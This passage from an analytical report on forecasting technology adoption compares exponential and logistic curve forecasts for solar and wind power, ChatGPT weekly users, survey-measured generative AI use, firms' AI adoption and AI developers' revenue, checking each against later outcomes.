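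Tankwa also warns that curve fits are especially likely to be overconfident for technologies in their formative phase, before they have spread widely. The hindcasts of 120 technologies support this, since the forecasts from 5% had the largest errors and needed wider intervals.

### Two forecasts for solar power

Solar power is the most prominent test of whether forecasters can estimate a ceiling before growth slows. In their August 2026 paper, Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast a median of about 85 petawatt-hours of solar generation a year in 2050, similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today. The world generated 31 petawatt-hours of electricity from all sources in 2024. The thesis version has almost the same median but a wider 90% interval, 13 to 470 petawatt-hours instead of 18 to 290.

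The range is so wide because solar growth is still nearly exponential. In the thesis, Wagenvoort estimates that solar has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its ceiling, with a median of 2.2%, and that wind power, whose growth has started to slow, has reached between 12% and 63%. The forecast for wind in 2050 is therefore narrower, at 4 to 17 petawatt-hours.

In a hindcast from 2010, the median forecast for solar was too low, and by 2024 the outcome was only just inside the 95% interval. The forecast for wind was mostly too high. The test was hard because solar supplied only 0.04% of the world's useful energy in 2010. By 2024 it supplied 2.4%, so today's data give a better starting point.

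Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden based their forecast on the history of growth in individual countries and got a very different result. According to North American Clean Energy's *Computational “Time Machine” Shows Solar and Wind On Track for 2°C Target*, their central projection is that solar will supply about 20% of the world's electricity in 2050 and onshore wind about 25%. If electricity generation doubled by then, solar's 20% would be about 12 petawatt-hours. That is a seventh of the median from Wagenvoort and colleagues and below the bottom of their 90% interval. The forecast evidently depends heavily on whether it is based on the history of other technologies or of individual countries.

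The naive exponential would be useless for forecasting 2050. Solar supplied about 1.9 petawatt-hours of useful energy in 2024, and growth of 30% a year would raise that to about 1,700 by 2050, about twenty times what the world uses today. The two S-curve forecasts differ sevenfold, but both are possible.

### Are new technologies spreading faster?

If adoption has sped up over time, forecasts that rely on old technologies will tend to be too slow for new ones. Across the 120 technologies, the early growth rate was about twice as high for series that began 70 years later. The ten information and communications technologies had a median rate of 34% a year, compared with 21% for the rest. On the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, a technology takes 17 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling at the faster rate and 28 years at the slower one. But ten technologies are too few for the difference between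 the groups to be statistically significant.

Wagenvoort points out that the acceleration may also be partly an illusion, because among technologies from recent decades, only the fast ones have had time to reach 80% of their ceiling and enter the database. A technology with an early growth rate of 10% a year takes about 47 years to go from 10% to 80% of its ceiling. If it reached 10% in 1990, it won't reach 80% until the late 2030s.

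In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) found that adoption lags, the delays before countries take up a new technology, fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. The fall may be overstated, because a technology invented after 2000 can't yet have shown a 50-year lag. Developing economies still use technologies only 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. This gap has widened for older technologies, but there are early signs that it is narrowing for those from after 2000.

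Some technologies still take decades to get started. WIPO's *Diffusion of clean technologies* measures the time from prototype to 1% market share. Nuclear power reached that share within 20 years in France, while direct reduced iron, made without a blast furnace, took six decades. Solar power needed more than half a century to gain a significant share. The 120-technology hindcasts began only once a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling, so they can't be used to predict how long that early wait will last.

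## Adoption of AI by individuals

Adoption of generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request, had almost no slow early phase. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and reported 100 million weekly users within a year.

OpenAI has announced a new figure every few months since then. Willison's *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year* (2024) gives the counts for November 2023 and August 2024, and Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) gives the one for December 2024. The 2025 figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), Willison (2025) and DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. The 2026 figures come from eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* and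 Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

| Date | Weekly users (millions) | Average growth a month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 | |
| End of August 2024 | 200 | 7% |
| Early December 2024 | 300 | 14% |
| Mid-February 2025 | 400 | 12% |
| End of March 2025 | 500 | 16% |
| Early August 2025 | 700 | 9% |
| Early October 2025 | 800 | 7% |
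| End of February 2026 | 900 | 2% |
| Early August 2026 | 1,000 | 2% |
| End of September 2026 | 1,200 | 10% |
| Early December 2026 | 1,200 | 0% |

The growth rates are rough because OpenAI rounds its figures and announces them at irregular intervals. Some of the September 2026 jump may also come from a change in what OpenAI counts. The News in Data notes that the company called the new figure "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could include users of its other products. But ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that Adam Fry, who leads consumer products for ChatGPT, credited ChatGPT itself with a gain of 200 million in two months.

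### A hindcast from October 2025

In early October 2025, a forecaster would have seen ChatGPT's weekly users grow from 100 million to 800 million in 23 months. That is three doublings, or one every 7.7 months, so the naive exponential is:

users after m months = 800 million × 2^(m/7.7)

A doubling time rounded to eight months gives a forecast of 1.6 billion for June 2026. The Information reported on 28 July that ChatGPT was still just short of 1 billion, so the forecast was more than 1.6 times the reported figure.

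On a logistic curve, log(y/(L − y)) rises by the same amount every month, so two observations are enough to draw the curve once the forecaster has chosen the ceiling L. With a ceiling of 2 billion, the working in millions of users is:

November 2023: log(100/1,900) = −2.94

October 2025: log(800/1,200) = −0.41

monthly rise: (2.94 − 0.41)/23 = 0.110

August 2026, ten months later: −0.41 + 1.10 = 0.70 (from unrounded figures)

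forecast: 2,000/(1 + e^(−0.70)) = 1,340

The right ceiling is debatable. The world has about 5.8 billion adults, and a reasonable guess is that 4.5 billion of them are online. One product is unlikely to attract them all. Fortune (2026) reports estimates from the data company Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of the market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Applying those shares to the 4.5 billion online adults gives ceilings of 3.1 billion and 2.0 billion. The table shows the forecasts for each ceiling, in billions of weekly users.

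| Forecast made in October 2025 | End of February 2026 | Early August 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive exponential | 1.26 | 1.98 | 2.37 |
| Logistic, all adults (5.8 billion) | 1.19 | 1.71 | 1.95 |
| Logistic, online adults (4.5 billion) | 1.17 | 1.64 | 1.85 |
| Logistic, 69% of online adults (3.1 billion) | 1.14 | 1.52 | 1.68 |
| Logistic, 45% of online adults (2.0 billion) | 1.07 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
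| No change | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Outcome | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Every curve was too high at every date. The naive exponential was too high by a factor of two after ten months, whereas forecasts of solar module costs typically take most of a decade to be that far off. The logistic was more accurate with a lower ceiling, but nobody could have used the 45% share in October 2025 because Apptopia had not yet measured it. With the older share, the logistic's forecast for August was too high by a factor of 1.5.

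A forecast of no change was more accurate than all the curves in February and August. By the end of September, only the logistic curves with ceilings of 2.0 and 3.1 billion were more accurate than the no-change forecast.

An S-curve with a ceiling of 1.1 billion users would have forecast 1.01 billion for early August, which was almost exactly right. But ChatGPT's user count passed that ceiling within two months. A forecaster who had judged the method by its accuracy in August would have concluded that ChatGPT was nearly finished growing.

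### Letting the data choose the ceiling

The forecaster could instead estimate the ceiling along with the curve's other parameters. An ordinary least-squares fit to the seven figures up to October 2025 gives a ceiling of about 2 billion users, but ceilings of 1.5 billion and 3 billion fit almost as well. All three curves typically miss the past figures by about 20 million users. The forecaster therefore can't tell from these figures whether the product is halfway to its ceiling or a quarter of the way there.

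Fitting the logarithms of the same figures, which gives the early counts as much weight as the later ones, produces no finite ceiling. Percentage growth was faster in early 2025 than in 2024, but a logistic's percentage growth can only slow, so the best-fitting logistic has an infinite ceiling, which makes it a pure exponential. Both methods are standard, so a forecaster could have defended either result.

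Raising the fitted ceiling to correct for the early-data bias that Wagenvoort found would have made this forecast worse. Growth fell from 7% to 2% a month right after the forecaster finished, and no logistic curve with a plausible ceiling slows that abruptly.

### The same test from earlier dates

A test from one starting date is weak evidence, so the next table repeats it from three earlier dates, each time using only the first figure and the latest one available at that date. Figures are in millions of weekly users.

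| Forecast made | Forecast for | Naive exponential | Logistic, ceiling 4.5 billion | Logistic, ceiling 2.0 billion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | August 2025 | 430 | 420 | 400 | 700 |
| December 2024 | October 2025 | 700 | 660 | 620 | 800 |
| March 2025 | February 2026 | 1,420 | 1,230 | 1,050 | 900 |
| October 2025 | August 2026 | 1,980 | 1,640 | 1,340 | 1,000 |

The typical error is a factor of 1.6 for the naive exponential, 1.5 for the logistic with the higher ceiling and 1.4 for the logistic with the lower ceiling. All three are more accurate than assuming no change, which has a typical error of 2.1. The naive exponential was more accurate than the logistics in both forecasts made in 2024, when growth was about to speed up, and less accurate in both made in 2025. If the ceiling is the number of online adults, the most natural choice for a forecaster, the logistic's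 overall advantage is too small to mean much in four overlapping forecasts of one product.

### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI had hoped to reach 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web, but reached that number about seven months late. The naive exponential forecast from October 2025 reaches 1 billion in the second half of December, about the same as the company's goal. A logistic forecast with a ceiling of 2 billion would have been only slightly more accurate, since it reaches 1 billion in late January 2026.

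Companies set goals partly to motivate staff, so a goal is not quite a forecast. The miss was also modest in terms of users, since the latest official count in January 2026 was still 800 million and the goal was 1.25 times that. When growth is slow, though, a small error in the number of users can mean a long delay in reaching the goal.

Early in 2026, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month (The Decoder, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*). At 10% a month, its 900 million users at the end of February would have grown to about 1.45 billion five months later, but the actual figure was about 1 billion. Altman had described current growth and had not promised that it would last. Still, the case shows that one month's growth rate can be a poor guide to the next five months, even for someone with the internal data.

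### One company's users are not everyone who uses AI

ChatGPT's user count can stall while AI adoption keeps growing, because people move to rivals. If the number of people using chatbots rose by half while ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% to 45.3%, ChatGPT would have 2% fewer users. Its count actually rose about 2.3-fold in 2025. If Apptopia's shares applied to all use worldwide, which is a generous assumption, the whole market would have grown about 3.5-fold. The sharp slowdown in ChatGPT's growth after October 2025 may therefore be due more to competition from Google than to weaker demand for AI.

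Constant exponential rates can also give absurd forecasts for new products. The News in Data cites estimates from the analytics company Similarweb that the mobile app of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, grew from 9 million monthly users in August 2025 to 157 million a year later. Another year of growth at that rate would bring it to 2.7 billion, more than twice ChatGPT's current count.

Adding up the companies' user totals counts many people more than once, because they use several products. In the 2024 survey by Bick and colleagues, 28.1% of American adults under 65 used ChatGPT, 16.6% used Google's Gemini, and 14.1% used AI built into other software, such as Microsoft Copilot. Those shares add up to 58.8%, but only 39.6% of respondents used any generative AI, so the sum overstates the number of users by about half.

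Companies also count users differently. Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini in May 2026, while Sensor Tower, which applies one method to every app, estimated 662 million. Sensor Tower's figures for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that month add up to 2.0 billion. If the overlap between the apps' users were the same as in the American survey, that would be about 1.4 billion people, not counting Meta AI or the Chinese chatbots.

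Even the ChatGPT count doesn't measure the number of people exactly. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* describes a footnote in OpenAI's 2025 study of its users. The study counted logged-in users by account and logged-out users by browser cookie, so someone who has two accounts or clears their cookies can be counted twice. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how often this happens, but it means the published figure could exceed the number of adults. It also isn't clear when OpenAI began to include logged-out users, and adding them would look like growth in the series.

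### What population surveys show

Surveys avoid most of these problems by asking a sample of people whether they use any generative AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 online every quarter since August 2024, copying the structure of the government's monthly labour survey. The share who use generative AI, at work or elsewhere, rose as follows in their tracker, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026).

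| Quarter | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 44.6% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 46.3% |
| First quarter 2025 | 48.0% |
| Second quarter 2025 | 51.9% |
| Third quarter 2025 | 54.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 55.9% |
| First quarter 2026 | 57.9% |
| Second quarter 2026 | 61.8% |

This series doesn't show the sudden changes seen in ChatGPT's user count. American adoption grew by 1.4 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025 and 1.9 in the first quarter of 2026, while ChatGPT's worldwide growth was slowing sharply.

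In a hindcast from the second quarter of 2025, the naive exponential predicts 63.4% adoption a year later. A logistic predicts 61.4% with a ceiling of 100% and 59.2% with a ceiling of 70%. Actual adoption was 61.8%, so the logistic with the 100% ceiling came closest of the three, but all were within three points. A straight line did about as well as that logistic, at 61.5%.

The forecasts diverge only later. An exponential that continues the average growth rate since 2024 would pass 100% adoption around the end of 2028. Logistic curves fitted to the first and last figures put adoption in spring 2030 at 89% if the ceiling is 100%, and at 70% if the ceiling is 70%.

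The level of adoption is less certain than the smooth trend suggests. The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick and colleagues, put adoption in late 2024 at nearly 40%, while the 2026 journal version puts it at 45%. The revision is as large as two quarters of growth. The survey recruits online, which might over-represent people who like technology, but its results for ChatGPT were close to those of a Pew Research Center survey that also reached people without internet access.

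### The personal computer and the internet at the same age

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick and colleagues, St. Louis Fed, 2024) reports that generative AI reached almost 40% of working-age adults in two years. The internet took about five years to reach that share and the personal computer about twelve. Bick and colleagues count from each technology's first mass-market product, which they take to be the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in 2022. They worded their survey questions to match those the government had asked about computers since 1984.

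Generative AI has spread faster than computers did mostly because of use outside work. After two years, 27% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 25% who used a computer at work three years after the IBM PC came out. Outside work, the figures were 34% and 5%. Computers were expensive, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free.

A logistic curve fitted to the internet's early years would have overestimated its later adoption. The internet reached 20% of Americans in year two and 60% in year seven. A logistic through those two points with a ceiling of 100% reaches 90% in year twelve, but the internet took about two decades after year seven to get there. Generative AI was at 62% three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. If its remaining growth is as slow as the internet's was, it will reach 90% in the 2040s, and the logistic forecast of 89% in 2030 will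 be far too high.

Other countries are at a different stage of adoption. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, estimated that about 10% of the world's adults used ChatGPT by July 2025 and that use was growing faster in lower-income countries. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found large gaps in AI adoption between the United States and Europe, which they link partly to how firms manage staff and whether firms encourage AI use. A curve fitted to American surveys therefore describes a population in which well over half of people have adopted AI. Most of the world may still be in the early part of the curve, where the ceiling is hardest to estimate.

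### Trying AI, using it weekly and using it for hours

"Adoption" can mean that someone has tried AI, uses it every week, or spends much of their day with it. The number of people who have ever tried AI should level off first, because it counts each person only once and falls only when people die. Weekly use can fall when people lose interest, and its ceiling is lower because some people who try AI never go back. Hours of use depend on how many tasks AI does well, so better models can raise the ceiling on hours, which, like telephone minutes, can keep growing after the number of users levels off.

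American data already show some of this. The table combines the tracker's overall rate with the work figures from FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the same survey.

| Measure | Third quarter 2024 | Second quarter 2026 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI | 44.6% | 61.8% | 20% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | 21% |
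| Work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% | 28% |
| Work hours it saved, by users' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% | 20% |

Hours of use grew fastest. They are also furthest from any ceiling, so the naive exponential forecast stays usable for longer. At 28% a year, AI would assist half of all work hours in about eight years, while the share of adults using it would reach 100% in less than three. A forecaster could reasonably use an S-curve for the share of adults and an exponential for hours over the same five years.

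ChatGPT's own figures show the same trend. Daily prompts rose from 1 billion in December 2024 to 2.5 billion by mid-2025, according to Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Prompts Climbs to 2.5 Billion Daily Prompts*, while weekly users rose from 300 million to more than 500 million. Daily prompts per weekly user therefore went from 3.3 to at most 5.

Few people use AI heavily so far. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of American users use it weekly, but only a quarter use it daily. Daily use may be growing proportionally faster than occasional use. In Gallup's polls of American employees, summarised in The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job*, occasional use at work rose from 21% to 45% between mid-2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and daily use from 4% to 10%. NORC's *AI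 Adoption Report* (2025) found that growth between April and August 2025 came not only from people experimenting but also from people going straight from no use to daily use.

Surveys disagree about whether use of AI at work is still growing. The Stanford lab notes that Gallup and Bick and colleagues both report adoption still rising towards half of workers, while Hartley and others report a decline. The decline could be noise or the result of different wording, but it could also be an early sign of the levelling off that an S-curve predicts. A forecaster who has to choose a ceiling for the curve now can't tell which.

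## Adoption and spending by firms

In 2026, estimates of the share of firms that use AI ranged from about 20% to nearly 90%. An S-curve forecast depends on how close adoption already is to its ceiling, so choosing the wrong estimate can be enough to make the forecast badly wrong.

### Why the estimates disagree

The lowest adoption figures come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The survey covers 1.2 million firms in rotating groups of 200,000. Each two-week round gets about 20,000 responses, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

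The Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", so a firm that used a chatbot only for marketing or accounts should have answered no. It then began asking about "any of its business functions". Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, points out that the reported share of firms using AI jumped from 10% in September 2025 to 17.3% in November. Joining the two series would show 73% growth in two months, nearly all of it due to the wording. Allen found that the jump ranged from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing, so no single correction can link the series.

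Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that in October 2026 an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI". The change seems to have had little effect. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the results, gives 24.6% for the last round under the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% for the next two.

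Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, counts a firm as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that the share was 55.9% in September 2026, in a sample of more than 85,000 businesses. Ramp's method misses firms whose staff use only free chatbots, but its customers have already chosen modern software to manage their spending, so they probably adopt AI earlier than most firms.

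The consulting company McKinsey reports the highest figure. Nearly nine in ten respondents to its 2026 survey said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. According to Benaich, the survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and 36% of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

Firm size explains some of the differences. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, so a survey that counts every firm equally mostly measures very small ones. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in each size group under 50 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

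The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta also weights by employees, but its survey of executives put adoption at 78% in November 2025. The Census paper suggests that sampling and the unit of analysis, which Allen thinks are probably the main reason the surveys differ, don't explain most of the gap between these two. Weighting by employees adds 14 points to the Census figure and leaves 46 points unexplained. Allen's other explanations probably account for much of the remaining gap. Firms may take the Census question to mean substantial use, and senior executives may feel pressure to say they use AI.

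Executives can also report that their firms use AI when they use very little of it themselves. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of AI use a week.

| Source | What it measures | Share using AI | Largest possible further growth |
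|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, November 2026 | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% | 4-fold |
| Ramp, September 2026 | Ramp's customers that paid for AI that month | 56% | 1.8-fold |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Firms whose executives report AI use | 69% | 1.4-fold |
| Atlanta Fed, November 2025 | The same, weighted by employees | 78% | 1.3-fold |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Respondents whose organisation uses AI | nearly 90% | 1.1-fold |

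By McKinsey's measure, adoption is almost complete, so a forecast of constant exponential growth would fail within a year. Such a forecast could work for several more years on the Census measure, because three-quarters of firms have yet to adopt AI. I would use the Census series to forecast the number of firms that adopt AI, because its sample is the most representative of American businesses.

### Plateaus that did not last

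Observers have said several times that firms' adoption of AI was levelling off. In June 2025, *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported that Ramp's measure of adoption had flattened after ten months of growth. In September 2025, the investment company Apollo published a chart of Census data showing that AI use by large firms had fallen from about 14% to 12%. Adoption then rose on both measures.

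Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported that adoption held at 45% in November 2025. Ramp suggested that the effect of the latest improvements in AI models had faded, but declined to say the boom was over. By March 2026 the share had risen to 50.4%, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026), so an S-curve with a ceiling of 45% would have been wrong within four months.

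This time the forecast would have been too high. Ramp's spring report noted that adoption had nearly doubled in the fourteen months since the start of 2025. Exponential growth at that pace gives 68% for September 2026. A logistic curve through the same two points gives 62% if the ceiling is 100%, and 58% if it is 70%. Actual adoption was 55.9%, so the logistic curve was closer, especially with the lower ceiling. Ramp also revised its method when it relaunched the index, which may account for part of the shortfall.

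The share of businesses using AI in Ramp's data was 56% in July 2026 and about the same in September, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that growth in adoption had slowed in August. These figures don't support the claim in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that the share was "rapidly approaching 100%", which Ramp gave as its reason for starting to track spending per employee. This may be another pause like those of 2025, or adoption may be close to the ceiling for Ramp's customers. The series doesn't show which.

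### Firms' own forecasts

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, which gives a forecast that doesn't depend on any curve. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares these expectations with actual use from 2023 to 2026. At first, adoption was slower than firms expected, then it was briefly faster, and more recently it has been close to expectations.

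*Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that firms' forecasts of AI use were within two percentage points of the outcome on average. Only about 5% of firms used AI in early 2024, so a two-point error would then have been 40% of the total. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%.

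Firms' expectations may be most useful for spotting a change of pace. Goldschlag found that expected use began to rise in August 2024, about six months before actual use departed from its old trend and sped up too. A curve fitted to past use in August 2024 could not have shown this acceleration. The share of firms using AI was about 4.6% at the start of 2024 and 5.7% that September. A naive exponential and a logistic curve through those points both give 8% for September 2025, but the actual share was 9.6%.

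The newer question allows a fuller comparison, with two six-month forecasts from December 2025 and April 2026. Every starting point and outcome is the average of four consecutive surveys, to reduce noise.

In December 2025 the new question was only weeks old, so the growth rate has to come from the old one, on which adoption had risen 68% in a year. Starting from 17.5% of firms, the naive exponential gives

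17.5% × 1.68^(1/2) = 22.7%

for June 2026. The logistic forecasts use the old question's growth in the same way. For the April forecast, the new question had enough data to supply its own growth rate. The firms' expectations come from Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) for December and from U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) for April. The Bureau gives only a range for the months up to early May, so the table shows the top of it.

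| Forecast | Made December 2025, for June 2026 | Made April 2026, for October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' expectations | 21% | at most 23% |
| Naive exponential | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 21.9% | 22.8% |
| Logistic, ceiling 50% | 21.1% | 22.6% |
| No change | 17.5% | 19.6% |
| Outcome | 20.9% | 24.4% |

Firms' expectations and the logistic with the lower ceiling were both almost exactly right for June. By October adoption had passed every forecast, and the naive exponential was the closest of the curves. Every forecast except the assumption of no change was within two points. Firms did about as well as the curves, and the choice between an exponential and an S-curve made little difference over six months.

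The choice between an exponential and a logistic curve greatly affects forecasts several years ahead. If the growth between December 2025 and October 2026 continued at the same percentage rate, every American firm would use AI by spring 2030. A logistic curve through the same two points gives 66% of firms by then if the ceiling is 100%, and 46% if the ceiling is 50%.

### One formula, many speeds

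A forecaster can also take the speed of an S-curve from other sources. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, used a logistic curve to model how quickly firms in five American technology regions would adopt AI agents. No long data series on agents exists, so they compared several sources for the curve's yearly growth parameter, k. The table adds the time each value implies for adoption to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling, which is 4.4/k years.

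| Basis | k | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the AI share of job adverts, 2019–2026 | 0.13 | 34 |
| Fit to McKinsey's surveys, 2017–2025 | 0.25 | 18 |
| Assumed for New York | 0.48 | 9 |
| Assumed for the San Francisco Bay Area | 0.85 | 5 |
| Implied by Gartner's projection for agents in business software | 2.1 | 2 |

Both fits are poor. The logistic explains 39% of the variation in the job adverts and 70% in McKinsey's nine yearly figures. The fit to the job adverts also misses their recent growth, because it averages several slow years with one fast one. A logistic with k = 0.13 can never grow faster than about 14% a year, but the share of adverts that mention AI rose 78% in eleven months, from 2.7% in March 2025 to 4.8% in February 2026.

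Gupta and Kumar set k at 0.85 for San Francisco because that value lies between the extremes. They then tested how this choice affects their main result, the share of 236 occupations that pass a threshold for moderate risk of displacement. In San Francisco by 2027, the share is 2.5% with k at 0.40, 70.8% at 0.85 and 87.3% at 1.20. By 2030 the range narrows to between 70% and 94%.

San Francisco comes ahead of Seattle and New York in every scenario, which they find somewhat reassuring. But the ranking follows largely from their assumptions, because they gave San Francisco the fastest growth, the earliest inflection point and the highest ceiling in each one.

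The Census figures since December 2025 imply a k of about 0.5 with a ceiling of 100%, and nearly 0.7 with a ceiling of 50%. Both values are in the middle of the table, but the series in it measure different things. The Census covers the use of any AI by all American firms, job adverts measure demand for staff with AI skills, McKinsey's series covers older forms of AI, and Gartner's projection concerns features that software companies add to their products. A growth parameter from one series is therefore of very little use in forecasting another, even though the logistic formula is the same.

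The assumed starting point is also doubtful. On Gupta and Kumar's curve, adoption of agents in San Francisco had already reached 62% in early 2025. Ramp's data on American businesses suggest much less use of autonomous AI even in late 2026. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens 2026, with Ara Kharazian) found that firms' token use is stable through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, as their card spending does. Agents working around the clock would produce a flatter pattern. This evidence is indirect, since staff may start agents on weekday mornings and leave them running, but it fits poorly with a market that passed its inflection point in 2024.

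### Ceilings that rise with ability

A logistic curve has a fixed ceiling. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, argues that this is wrong for AI because the set of tasks AI can do keeps growing, so a firm that changes nothing falls further behind what is possible each year. Barr cites a rise in the best score on the MMLU academic exam from 43% to 93% between 2020 and 2024, and a doubling every seven months in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

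Barr therefore models a firm's progress as three successive logistic waves, each with its own speed and inflection point. A forecaster who fits one logistic while the first wave is flattening will mistake that wave's ceiling for the final one. For example, if assistants that answer questions bring in 20% of firms, AI built into business software another 30%, and agents a further 30%, a single curve fitted near the end of the first wave would give a ceiling of about 20%, when the true one is 80%.

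The false plateaus in Ramp's series seem to fit this pattern, and Ramp attributed them to the effect of recent improvements wearing off. But waves are much easier to identify in hindsight. A three-wave model also has nine unknowns, and past data contain no information about waves that haven't begun. Barr acknowledges that some of the index's parameters are assumptions and others are the author's own scores. The check against company results used only ten firms. The argument is a good reason to treat a fitted ceiling as a minimum, but it doesn't give a better estimate of the ceiling.

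### Spending per firm

An adoption rate counts a firm that buys one subscription the same as a firm that runs its business on AI. In Ramp's summer 2026 report, the median firm among the top 1% of adopters spent $7,401 per employee a month, while the median adopter spent $12, according to TechInformed. If the median adopter raised its spending tenfold, it would still spend about a sixtieth as much per employee as the median firm in the top 1%, and the adoption rate would not change.

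Spending therefore has no population ceiling, so an exponential forecast can last longer. It can still fail, because buyers may switch to cheaper models. In *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*, Kharazian (2026) expects cheap, capable models to threaten the growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October 2026 from the month before, to a new peak. At that monthly rate, spending would grow 22% in a year. One month is a weak basis for a yearly forecast, but Kharazian also writes that assumptions of rapid growth in AI spending are starting to break down.

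### Revenue forecasts for OpenAI and Anthropic

In earlier years, the developers' revenue grew far faster than that. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* gives its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) as $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. In a February 2026 interview, Dario Amodei gave Anthropic's as about $100 million, $1 billion and $9 billion to $10 billion for the same years. The table extends each company's 2024 growth into 2025.

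| Company | 2023 | 2024 | Naive exponential for 2025 | Outcome for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $2 billion | $6 billion | $18 billion | over $20 billion |
| Anthropic | $0.1 billion | $1 billion | $10 billion | $9–10 billion |

Both forecasts were within about 10% of the outcome, which is very accurate for quantities that were growing three- and tenfold a year. A logistic curve would have needed a revenue ceiling that nobody could have justified, and any ceiling would have made the OpenAI forecast worse.

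In 2024, OpenAI told investors to expect revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025, but it took in about $13 billion. Anthropic's revenue then grew faster than its trend of tenfold yearly growth. From $9 billion at the end of 2025, that trend would have given annualised revenue of about $17 billion by April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had passed $30 billion.

Extrapolating past growth gave forecasts that were about right for 2025 and too low for Anthropic in early 2026. The Ramp figures for the autumn are a reason for caution about extrapolating further. For business spending to keep tripling every year, as a forecaster might have assumed in October, it would have had to grow by nearly 10% a month. The Ramp figures cover only American businesses, however, and the companies also sell to consumers and to firms abroad.

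### Does organisational change set the pace?

In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but think that forecasts extrapolated from capability will predict its effects too early, because firms must first redesign jobs and processes.

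Executives' reports are consistent with this. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

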